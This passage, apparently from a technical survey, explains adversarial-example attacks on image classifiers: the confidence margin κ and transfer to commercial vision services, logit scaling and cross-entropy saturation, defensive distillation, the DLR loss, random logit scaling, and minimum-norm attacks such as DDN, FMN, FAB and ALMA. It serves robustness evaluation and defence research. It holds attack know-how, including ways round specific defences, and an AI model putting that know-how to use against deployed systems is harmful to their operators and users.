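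Zhang and colleagues build the offset into the constraint by requiring the score margin to fall below a small negative number. Their attack normally alternates between steps towards the boundary and steps that shorten the perturbation. In their experiments, the last 20 steps all went towards the boundary, so that the search would not end just short of a misclassification. DeepFool's 2% overshoot serves the same purpose and produces a lead of 0.02 in the two-pixel example.

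### Fooling a second model

Much larger values of κ are useful when the example has to work on a model the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker then builds the example on a different model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers to the target. Two classifiers trained for the same task often have similar but not identical boundaries, so an image that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's.

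A larger κ can fool a second classifier whose boundary is a little farther away, but not one whose boundary lies in an unrelated direction. Suppose the second classifier in the two-pixel example has the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.2. The κ = 0 image has a margin of 0.3 on this classifier, which still labels it correctly, but any κ above 0.3 fools both classifiers. If the second margin is instead 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, which also starts at 1, darkening the pixels in the ratio 3 to 4 leaves it at 1 however large the step, because the two gradients are perpendicular.

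Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks of the same design, each on half of the training data. They built adversarial examples on one network with confidence margins κ from 0 to 40 and applied them to the other. The share that transferred rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then stayed close to 100%. At κ = 20, the first network assigns the target class about 500 million times the probability of any other class.

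Carlini and Wagner then replaced the second network with one trained by defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to stop earlier attacks. Defensive distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of a previous network, and divides both networks' logits by a constant (here 100) during training. The examples still transferred, but the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. Because the attack doesn't need the defended network's gradients, it can expose gradient masking, where direct attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend this test for any new defence.

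Increasing κ further eventually reduces transfer. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the distillation test with 9,000 MNIST examples for each κ. Transfer peaked at κ = 50, then fell for random and hardest target classes because the attack often could not reach such a large margin even on the undefended network.

### Weaker results on larger models

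Two models that share a design and are each trained on half of MNIST offer close to ideal conditions for transfer. On 18 ImageNet models, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that a larger κ raised the transfer of Carlini and Wagner's attack only slightly and reduced its success on the original model. Iterated fast gradient sign attacks transferred much better. *TREND* (2020) reported more favourable results for a larger κ. Raising it from 0 to 30 increased transfer, but it also increased the L2 and L∞ size of the perturbations.

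Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, provide the strongest evidence against relying on κ. They sent adversarial images to the commercial vision services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, and recorded the wrong class's lead on the surrogate in both logits and probabilities. Transfer rose almost linearly with the probability lead on all four services, but rose clearly with the logit lead only on Baidu's. In a direct test with one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 reduced the number of adversarial examples by about a quarter and did not improve transfer to Amazon's service.

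Part of this happens because the probability gap quickly approaches 1 as the logit lead grows. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 already gives a probability gap of 0.987, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9999. If the probability gap is what matters, raising κ from 60 to 200 cannot have any effect. But this doesn't explain the MNIST result, where transfer kept improving between κ = 10 and κ = 20, after the probabilities had levelled off.

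Raising κ also makes the perturbation larger, which complicates all of these comparisons. Across the attacks that Mao and colleagues tested on object images, the correlation between average L2 size and the share of images misclassified exceeded 0.8. They also tried random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, redrawing it until the surrogate made a mistake. This method uses no gradient and sets no target margin, yet the noise fooled the four services on 16.5% to 39.1% of images. Some of the benefit credited to κ may therefore come from perturbation size alone.

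### Later evidence on margin and transfer

Attacks with a fixed budget give a somewhat cleaner test because they cap the perturbation's size in advance. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) provides such a test for targeted attacks. Under cross-entropy, the target logit's lead over the others stopped growing early because the gradient fades as the target's probability nears 1. Adjusting the logits so that the lead kept growing improved transfer. But *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that the best adjustment depends on the surrogate. Dividing the logits by 5 suited one network and dividing by 10 suited another, while a third did better with a method that changes the margin directly.

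The choice of models affects transfer far more than the choice of loss. In the random-target tests of *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), the basic margin-loss attack transferred between 0.6% and 71% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On six of those pairs, a loss that only raises the target's logit gave rates within four percentage points of the margin loss. Where the attack acts on the image also matters. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), spreading a targeted attack across the whole image raised success from 25.8% to 36.1% for the least likely target classes, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same target-logit loss.

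Other recent work suggests that success on one model can be a poor predictor of success on another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that transfer fell sharply under stricter tests, such as requiring a chosen target class, even where success on the surrogate stayed high. Using a more robust surrogate does not reliably improve transfer either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found that the correlation with transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack.

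Perturbations can fail almost completely to transfer between models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes perturbations that make a model's confidence a poor guide to whether its answer is right. It measures this with AUROC, which is 1 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Perturbations built on Gemma-3-12B lowered that model's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.51, but lowered the AUROC of three other models by no more than 0.024 on average. The attack targets confidence instead of the label, so the results are not direct evidence about κ.

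### A procedure for setting κ

If the aim is to measure robustness or to fool one known model:

1. Run the attack with κ = 0 and keep the closest misclassified image.
2. Save that image in its final format, reload it and classify it several times, varying the batch. If the label stays wrong, report the distance of the saved image.
3. If the correct label returns, try greedy repair. If that isn't enough, set κ to twice the largest logit change seen between runs and double it until the wrong label holds.

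If the example has to fool a second model:

1. Set some images aside for tuning and try a range of values, such as κ = 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40.
2. For each κ, divide the number of examples that fool the second model by the number of images attacked. Leaving out images on which the attack failed would hide the cost of a large κ.
3. Take the smallest κ at which this rate levels off.
4. Lengthen the κ = 0 perturbations to the same L2 size and test them as well. If they transfer equally often, the gain came from size and not from the higher margin.
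5. If the rate stays low at every κ, change the surrogate or the attack, because the two models probably respond to different directions.

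## How the scale of the scores affects the attack

The confidence margin κ has the same units as the logits, so how strict a given κ is depends on how large the network's logits are. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant preserves their order, so the classifier's labels and its closest adversarial examples don't change, but the loss that guides the attack can change a great deal.

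Suppose an image has logits (5, 3, 1) and the first class is the true one. The table shows what happens in 32-bit arithmetic, which most attack code uses, when we divide or multiply the logits by ten.

| Logits | True class's probability | Cross-entropy | Score margin | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.402 | 0.912 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10) | 1 | 0 | 20 | −0.5 |

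### Effects on the penalty weight and κ

In a minimum-norm attack that adds a loss weighted by c to the distance, multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect as multiplying c by 100. In the two-pixel example, the margin then starts at 100 and its gradient is (300, 400). The boundary is still 0.2 away under L2, but the smallest c for which the attack reaches it falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

Searching for c, unlike fixing it, corrects for the scale of the logits, but it takes extra runs. If the logits are 100 times smaller than in the original example, the attack needs c = 8. A search that starts at 0.01 and doubles c each time reaches a large enough value on its eleventh run, while an attack with c fixed at 1 moves the image by only 0.025 and fails.

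Scale also changes how large a perturbation a given κ requires. At κ = 1, the original classifier needs an L2 perturbation of 0.4. With logits ten times larger, the margin has to fall from 10 to −1 and its gradient has length 50, so the perturbation is 11/50 = 0.22. With logits ten times smaller, the wrong class can lead by at most 0.25 in a valid image, so κ = 1 is impossible. At κ = 0, the perturbation is 0.2 at every scale. Evaluators who need a positive κ on several networks could set it as a fraction of each network's average margin on clean images.

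### Why cross-entropy saturates

For true class y, untargeted cross-entropy is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the probability pᵢ. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so this equals

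Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y).

Multiplying the logits by ten, from (5, 3, 1) to (50, 30, 10), reduces the weights pᵢ from 0.117 and 0.016 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The gradients of the logits become ten times larger, but this offsets almost none of the reduction.

PGD under L∞ uses the gradient's sign and ignores its size, so large logits harm it through rounding. With logits of (50, 30, 10), p_y − 1 rounds to zero, so the gradient no longer pushes the true class's logit down, but it still pushes the second class's logit up. With logits of (500, 300, 100), the second class's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, and PGD stays where it started.

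With more than two classes, scale also changes the direction of the gradient. The second class's weight in the gradient is 1.2 times the third's when the logits are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), 7.4 times when they are (5, 3, 1) and nearly 500 million times when they are (50, 30, 10). Cross-entropy therefore pushes towards all the wrong classes about equally when the logits are small, but concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class when they are large, as the margin loss does, until rounding affects the gradient.

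### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation appeared to work mostly because of this saturation. During training, the defence divides the logits by a constant T (the temperature), so the network has to learn logits about T times larger than usual to reach confident probabilities. The defence drops the division at test time, but the logits remain large.

Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average in a network distilled at T = 100, compared with 5.8 in an undistilled network. In the distilled network, the wrong classes' probabilities rounded to zero in most cases, and so did the gradient. The original evaluation of defensive distillation had reported that the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

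The L-BFGS attack, for example, stopped without making progress. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with their loss on the logits, and they point out that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also restore its gradients. They also attribute DeepFool's failure to zero gradients, but that can only apply to a version of DeepFool that works on probabilities. On logits, DeepFool divides the gap between two logits by the length of the gap's gradient, and scaling the logits doesn't change this ratio.

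Saturation doesn't explain every failure. One version of JSMA, the greedy L0 attack, uses the logits directly and still failed. It treats all changes in the logits as equally important, so it may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the second increase has no effect on the label. Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits make this worse. The fast gradient sign method failed even after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

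Their own attacks, which use the logit margin, succeeded on every image under L0, L2 and L∞. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2, but less so for CIFAR-10, where it rose from 0.33 to 0.60. The temperature itself doesn't seem to help, since its correlation with the average distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks trained with T between 1 and 100. That test left out CIFAR-10, so the reason for the larger increase there is unclear.

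### The DLR loss

Networks can also saturate the softmax without a temperature. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with cross-entropy on a defended CIFAR-10 network after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

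Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which an attack maximises. Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on be the logits in decreasing order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator is the score margin. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all of them changes neither, so the loss stays the same in both cases. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image, reaches 0 at the decision boundary, and is positive beyond it.

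The loss needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-highest logit. If the denominator used the second-highest logit instead, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

The targeted version needs four classes:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The old denominator would fail here whenever the target ranks third. With logits (5, 3, 1) and the last class as the target, the numerator and denominator are both 4, and their ratio stays at 1 as the logits move. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this.

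Dividing by a logit difference also gives the attack a gradient towards lowering the third logit, which brings the image no closer to an error. At (5, 3, 1), where the first logit is the true class's, the loss rises by 0.25 per unit increase in the second logit and by 0.125 per unit decrease in either the first or the third. If the second and third logits are nearly tied, as in (5, 1.1, 1), almost all of the gradient acts to separate them, and the rate for the true class's logit drops to 0.006. The problem fades as the image approaches the boundary, because the gradient with respect to the third logit is proportional to the score margin. Croce and Hein consider the denominator an advantage because it favours images whose top two logits are close together and well above the third.

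### Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR compared

Croce and Hein tested the three losses on 43 models defended against L∞ attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the fixed-step-size version of PGD that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
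| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The two losses based on logit differences, DLR and the margin loss, both clearly beat cross-entropy. DLR's lead over the margin loss in the Auto-PGD averages comes entirely from three models, so it is less solid than it appears. On those three, Auto-PGD left robust accuracies of about 64%, 55% and 64% with the margin loss, but 49%, 40% and 37% with DLR. On the other 40 models, the margin loss was ahead by about 0.4 points on average. For L2 defences, the choice of loss made little difference.

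The network from the rescaling test is one of the models on which the margin loss won. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy from 81% on clean images to 79% with cross-entropy, about 44% with DLR and about 40% with the margin loss. The plain margin was therefore enough to solve the saturation problem on this network.

Scale invariance can't explain DLR's large advantage either. Under L∞, Auto-PGD takes signed steps, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the margin's gradient unless the numbers become too large or small to store. DLR's advantage on the three models must come from its denominator changing the direction of the search.

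Croce and Hein argue that DLR's worst failures are less severe than those of other losses. When they took the best result from any version of PGD or Auto-PGD on each model, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The targeted form of DLR, run against nine target classes, was stronger than the untargeted form on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but usually weaker on MNIST. In the main AutoAttack tests, targeted DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

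### Attacks that rescale the logits

An attacker with full access to a network can also choose the scale of its scores by multiplying them by a factor. The attack uses this factor only while building the perturbation, and the unmodified network still classifies the perturbed input.

Croce and Hein's FAB paper shows how much the scale of the logits can matter. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss as a defence, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced that to 2.5%. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as linear, left 0.3% without any rescaling. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the image FAB returns. Like DeepFool,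 FAB uses logit gaps only in ratio to their gradients.

Sometimes an attack works better with larger logits. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked GAIRAT, a defence that gives more weight in training to images near the decision boundary. They multiplied the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100 and found that a factor of 10 reduced accuracy the most. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

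| Training method | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT looks the most robust of the three methods with the original logits, but it is the least robust when each method is attacked at its worst scale. The original scale is already the worst for the other two methods, so changing the scale lowers only GAIRAT's measured robustness.

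GAIRAT's small logits explain the effect of the factor of 10 better than vanished gradients, the explanation that Hitaj and colleagues give. When logits are small, the cross-entropy gradient is spread over all the wrong classes, and the larger scale concentrates it on the wrong class with the highest score. Hitaj and colleagues cite the rescaling test on the saturated network, but Croce and Hein divided the logits in that test, and multiplying them makes saturation worse. If the small logits are the cause, the margin loss should expose the same weakness without a search over scales. Hitaj and colleagues left the test with DLR for later work.

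Because the useful factor can be above or below 1, an evaluator who relies on cross-entropy should try several, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and count an image as robust only if the attack fails with every one. The share of gradient entries that are exactly zero is quick to compute and can indicate saturation, but it would not reveal GAIRAT's problem if the explanation above is right.

Another approach removes the scale from cross-entropy itself. A network's last layer usually computes each logit as the inner product of that class's weight vector and a feature vector, plus a constant. The inner product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the cosine and feeds it to the softmax in place of the logit. On one adversarially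 trained network, multiplying the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 changed the result of ordinary PGD considerably, but the result of the scale-invariant attack remained stable.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so they can't saturate the softmax on their own. With ten classes, the true class's probability can't exceed 0.45. Xu and colleagues therefore multiply the cosines by a constant s. This reintroduces a scale, but the attacker has to choose it and the defender no longer controls it.

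Unlike DLR, the cosine loss can also disagree with the network's predicted label. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 2 and 1, the feature vector has length 1, and its cosines with them are 0.5 and 0.8. Ignoring the added constants, the logits are 1.0 and 0.8, so the network predicts the first class although the second has the higher cosine.

### Random scaling as a defence

A defender can change the scale of the logits on purpose to mislead an attack. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies them by a new random factor for each query, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This doesn't change the predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same.

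The defence multiplies a model's scores by a random factor to mislead attackers who can't compute gradients but can send images to the model and see its scores. One such attack, Square, adds random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps a change if the score margin falls. Suppose the true margin is 2. If a useful change lowers it to 1.8 but the random factor is 9, the attacker sees 16.2 and rejects the change. If a harmful change raises it to 2.2 but the factor is 0.6, the attacker sees 1.32 and keeps the change. If the attack then compares later changes with 1.32, it will reject nearly all of them, including useful ones.

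On a CIFAR-10 network without the defence, Square succeeded on all 1,000 test images with an L∞ budget of 0.05. Random factors up to 10 cut this to 60%, and factors up to 1,000 cut it to 43%. The benefit was smaller in other tests. On all 10,000 test images, Square succeeded on 69% and 53% with the same two ranges. With twice the budget, it succeeded on 94% and 85% of the 1,000 images.

The defence makes the network's confidence scores less reliable. The expected calibration error, which measures how far the network's confidence is from its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. Three other defences that add random noise to the input, the features or the output lowered accuracy, by up to 4 points on CIFAR-10.

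Random scaling does nothing against attacks that use only the label, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, though such attacks usually need many more queries. An attacker with white-box access can remove the scaling factor. The defence should also have no effect on examples built on a surrogate model, because it does not change the model's decisions.

The defence is also weaker against attackers who average the scores from repeated queries. When the Square attack sent each candidate image 10 times and averaged the scores, it succeeded on 43% to 55% of images, depending on the range of factors. With 100 repeats, it succeeded on 72% to 74%, compared with about 84% against the noise defences.

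However, averaging uses more queries than necessary to remove a common factor. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and receives the scaled logits. Such an attacker could use the DLR loss, which cancels the factor in a single query. Logits of (5, 3, 1) give a loss of −0.5 whether the factor is 0.6 or 900. Square could therefore run on DLR and get the same values as on the undefended network. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this attack, and their results for averaging probably understate what an informed attacker could do.

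Returning probabilities instead of logits would not fully fix this weakness. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits multiplied by the scaling factor, so ratios of these differences also cancel the factor. Very large factors hide the information because they make the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, but the attacker can repeat the query until a smaller factor comes up.

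Related defences have also done worse once attackers adapted. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked AAA, which alters the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves. The Square attack succeeded on 46% of images against AAA, and on 81% when it reversed direction after every 10 failed steps. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) likewise reports that adaptive attacks can bypass the leading add-on defence that disturbs a model's scores.

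## Methods that adjust the weight or the size limit during the attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps c, the weight on the classification term, fixed for up to thousands of iterations, checks whether the run succeeded, and starts again with a different c. If c is too large, the run keeps using it to the end, even if the image overshot the decision boundary on the first step. Later attacks make an adjustment after every step. Some replace c with a limit on the size of the perturbation and adjust that limit, while others keep the weight and update it.

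### DDN: a radius that grows and shrinks

DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the radius ε of that sphere. Rony and colleagues start with δ = 0 and ε = 1, and each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image and rescale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by the step size and add it to δ. (A targeted attack subtracts it.)
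3. Shrink ε by 5% if the classifier mislabels the current image, and enlarge it by 5% if not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 256 levels.

The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, following a cosine curve. The attack returns the closest misclassified image it found.

Steps 2 and 4 together turn the perturbation in a better direction. In the two-pixel example, suppose the search has reached δ = (−0.334, 0), which fools the classifier by darkening only the first pixel. A step of 0.1 adds (−0.06, −0.08), and rescaling the result to a 5% smaller radius gives about (−0.311, −0.063). The new perturbation is shorter, but the wrong class leads by 0.185 instead of 0.002.

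In this example, DDN moves straight down the gradient from the original image, so only the radius matters. The radius rises to 1.05 on the first iteration, then falls to 0.203 over 32 reductions. The next reduction puts the image back on the correct side of the boundary, and after that the radius mostly alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it slowly declines until one increase is no longer enough to cross the boundary. It then grows twice in a row, and the slow decline resumes. Without rounding, the closest adversarial example found in 100 iterations is at a distance of 0.2001, on iteration 86.

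Rony and colleagues chose the 5% rate to suit a budget of 100 iterations. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one value by one level, or about 0.004. Reducing the radius by 5% 100 times brings it from 1 to about 0.006, which is close enough for rounding to make up the difference.

On ImageNet, DDN took under 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours. Both needed about six seconds to compute one gradient for all 1,000 images, so DDN was faster only because it computed fewer gradients, 100 instead of an average of 21,309. DDN's perturbations were also smaller, with a mean L2 distance of 0.38 compared with 0.47, although it failed on four images. With 300 iterations, it took about half an hour and succeeded on all of them.

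The older attack found slightly smaller perturbations in some other tests. Its mean distance in untargeted attacks on MNIST was 1.40, while DDN's was 1.42 even after 1,000 iterations. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the means were 0.280 for the older attack and 0.287 for DDN. DDN did better in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with a mean of 0.148 compared with 0.154.

### FMN: a better first guess and other norms

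DDN always stretches or shrinks δ to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues point out that this causes trouble under other norms, especially sparse ones, because it limits how freely the search can explore. Their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, keeps the idea of a moving radius and changes most of the details:

- The loss is the score margin instead of cross-entropy.
- The projection shortens δ if it is longer than ε, but never lengthens it.
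- Until the first success, ε is the current size of δ plus an estimate of the remaining distance, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
- After the first success, ε grows or shrinks by a percentage that decays towards 0.01%, so the swings around the boundary die out. When ε shrinks, it also drops to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The classifier in the two-pixel example is linear, so the first estimate is exact (0.2 under L2). On a deep network the estimate is only approximate, and FMN recomputes it at every iteration until it finds an adversarial example.

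FMN uses a different projection for each norm. Under L∞, it clips each change to between −ε and ε. Under L0, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. Under L1, it reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is ε. With a step size of 1, the L1 search in the example first reaches (−0.025, −0.225), which leaves a margin of 0.025. The second iteration raises ε to 0.256, and the projection removes the first pixel's change, leaving only the better pixel changed without any explicit sparsity term. The result, (0, −0.256), fools the classifier.

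The exact L2 estimate puts the image on the boundary, and Pintor and colleagues count a tie as a failure. The margin is then zero, so the next estimate adds nothing to the radius, and in exact arithmetic the attack would stay there without ever succeeding. In practice, the attack depends on rounding errors or the network's curvature to cross the boundary. An overshoot like DeepFool's would be safer.

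FMN can also start from an image of another class. It runs a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary, then runs its usual iterations from that point.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They allowed 1,000 queries per run and kept the best result for each image from 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points. Under L1, FMN's median distances were 3.04, 3.43 and 8.26. The next best attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary, had medians of 3.75, 4.29 and 8.62. Under L2, FMN's medians were slightly smaller than DDN's on two networks and equal on the third.

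FMN's L1 advantage grew when each attack used the same settings for every image. On the third network, FMN's median perturbation rose to 9.52 and the boundary-following attack's to 17.13. Few evaluators will tune an attack separately for each image, so this comparison is closer to ordinary use.

### Tuning FMN

Users of FMN must still choose a loss, an optimiser and a step-size schedule. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes all three interchangeable and uses a program to pick the settings. It combines each of three losses (cross-entropy, the score margin and DLR) with four optimiser setups, giving 12 combinations. Two of the setups use plain gradient descent with different schedules, and the other two use different versions of Adam. For each combination, the program runs 32 trials on 128 images. The first eight trials use widely spread settings. The program chooses settings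 for the remaining 24 with a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size for untried settings.

The tests used the L∞ norm and covered nine CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, all adversarially trained. At the standard budgets, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points lower under the top-ranked combination than under default FMN, which is a large gap between two versions of the same attack. The top-ranked combination used the DLR loss on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but the plain score margin on two of the three ImageNet models.

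Some of the improvement comes from changes to the algorithm rather than from tuning. Mura and colleagues replaced FMN's gradient step, which rescales the gradient by its L2 length, with the signed step that PGD uses under L∞. They also began with no limit on the radius and removed the distance estimate, which in their preliminary tests made the early steps more efficient but hardly changed the final result.

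They report beating Auto-PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. For that count, they compared whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images with the better of two Auto-PGD runs. On its own, the combination that ranked first during tuning beat Auto-PGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. On ImageNet, the top-ranked combination alone won on all three models.

Tuning one combination took 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single FMN run on the same batch. Tuning all 12 would take around 50 minutes and would have to be repeated for each new model. That is little time for a model that many people will evaluate or cite. A more modest option is gradient descent with a cosine schedule and the DLR loss, which was among the top three combinations on every CIFAR-10 model and differs from default FMN mainly in its loss.

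### Attacks that follow the boundary

DeepFool, FAB and MarginAttack also avoid a search for c, but they steer by the estimated position of the boundary.

Each of DeepFool's jumps starts from the latest point, so on a curved boundary nothing pulls the search back towards the original image.

Croce and Hein designed FAB to keep the search close to the original image. At each iteration, it finds two points on a linear estimate of the decision boundary, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of them. The weight on the second point is capped (at 0.1 in one of their tests) because the estimate is reliable only near the current image. Both projections account exactly for the valid pixel range, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. FAB then lengthens the step slightly to cross the boundary. Each time it finds an adversarial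 example, it moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues.

In the example, a 5% stretch takes FAB to a perturbation of 0.21, and the backward step then takes it to 0.189. Finally, FAB searches the line between the closest success and the original image for the crossing point, using the score gaps at the two ends. The printed formula for this search mistakenly adds the two gaps in the denominator instead of subtracting one from the other, which would lengthen the perturbation in the example from 0.21 to 0.221. With the correct sign, the result is 0.2.

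FAB has no step size to tune, but it needs the gradient of every class's logit, so 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 require about 1,000 backward passes. For ImageNet, evaluators use a version that considers one target class at a time.

MarginAttack, a zero-confidence attack by Zhang and colleagues, moves toward the decision boundary and shortens the perturbation in separate steps, while FAB does both at once with a weighted average.

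In 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced APGDmin, which adds a moving radius to Auto-PGD, an attack that normally needs a fixed budget. APGDmin estimates its first radius the same way as FMN, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure, by amounts that decay over the run. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so steps don't become too large when the radius shrinks. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example so far. Under L1, it keeps the sparse update steps and exact projection of the fixed-budget version.

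### Estimating the multiplier

All of these attacks need a projection, either onto a ball of a given size or onto a boundary, and this projection is easy to compute for only some distances. An attack that keeps the distance in its objective needs only the distance's gradient, but finding the right weight without a separate search is difficult.

Augmented Lagrangian methods, which CAP uses for constraints on tabular data, estimate the weight from how far the current solution is from satisfying the constraint. Let h be a constraint value that is positive while the label is correct and negative once it is wrong. The method minimises

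D(x, x + δ) + P(h).

The penalty P depends on μ, the current estimate of the Lagrange multiplier, and ρ, which controls how sharply the penalty bends. After each minimisation, the method sets μ to the slope of P at the resulting value of h.

In their ALMA attack, Rony and colleagues use a penalty called P2:

P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 when h ≥ 0
P(h) = μh / (1 − ρh) when h < 0.

Its slope, which gives the new μ, is

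P′(h) = μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 when h ≥ 0
P′(h) = μ / (1 − ρh)² when h < 0.

When h = 0, the image is on the boundary and the slope equals μ, so the weight stops changing. The weight rises while the label is correct, because the slope is larger than μ, and falls once the label is wrong and the slope is smaller. The size of the change depends on how far h is from zero, whereas a binary search for c uses only whether the attack succeeded.

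The two-pixel example shows the estimate converging. Take the score margin as h and squared L2 distance as D, keep ρ = 1, start from μ = 1 and minimise exactly each time:

| Minimisation | μ used | L2 distance reached | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.265 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.206 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.202 | 0.081 |

The distance approaches 0.2 and μ approaches 0.08, the multiplier for this problem. Adjusting μ helps with real optimisers, which overshoot when the weight is far above the multiplier. With an exact optimiser, it is no faster than the hinge, which reaches 0.2 in a single run at c = 1.

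### ALMA

Five full minimisations would cost as much as five rounds of a search for c. Rony and colleagues found the standard method uncompetitive for this reason, so ALMA updates the image and the weight together at every iteration:

1. Compute the logits and the constraint value h, which is the DLR loss with its sign reversed.
2. Compute the slope of P at h, and blend it with the old μ.
3. Take a gradient step on D + P and clip the image to the valid range.
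4. Every ten iterations, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has had no success yet and h has fallen by less than 5%.

At the end, ALMA returns the closest misclassified image.

For an image with logits (5, 3, 1), where the first belongs to the true class, h is 0.5. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125. For long runs, Rony and colleagues blend 90% of the old weight with 10% of the slope, so the new μ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.125 = 1.1125. If the first two logits were swapped, so that a wrong class had the highest, h would be −0.5, the slope would be 1/1.5², or about 0.444, and the new μ would be about 0.944.

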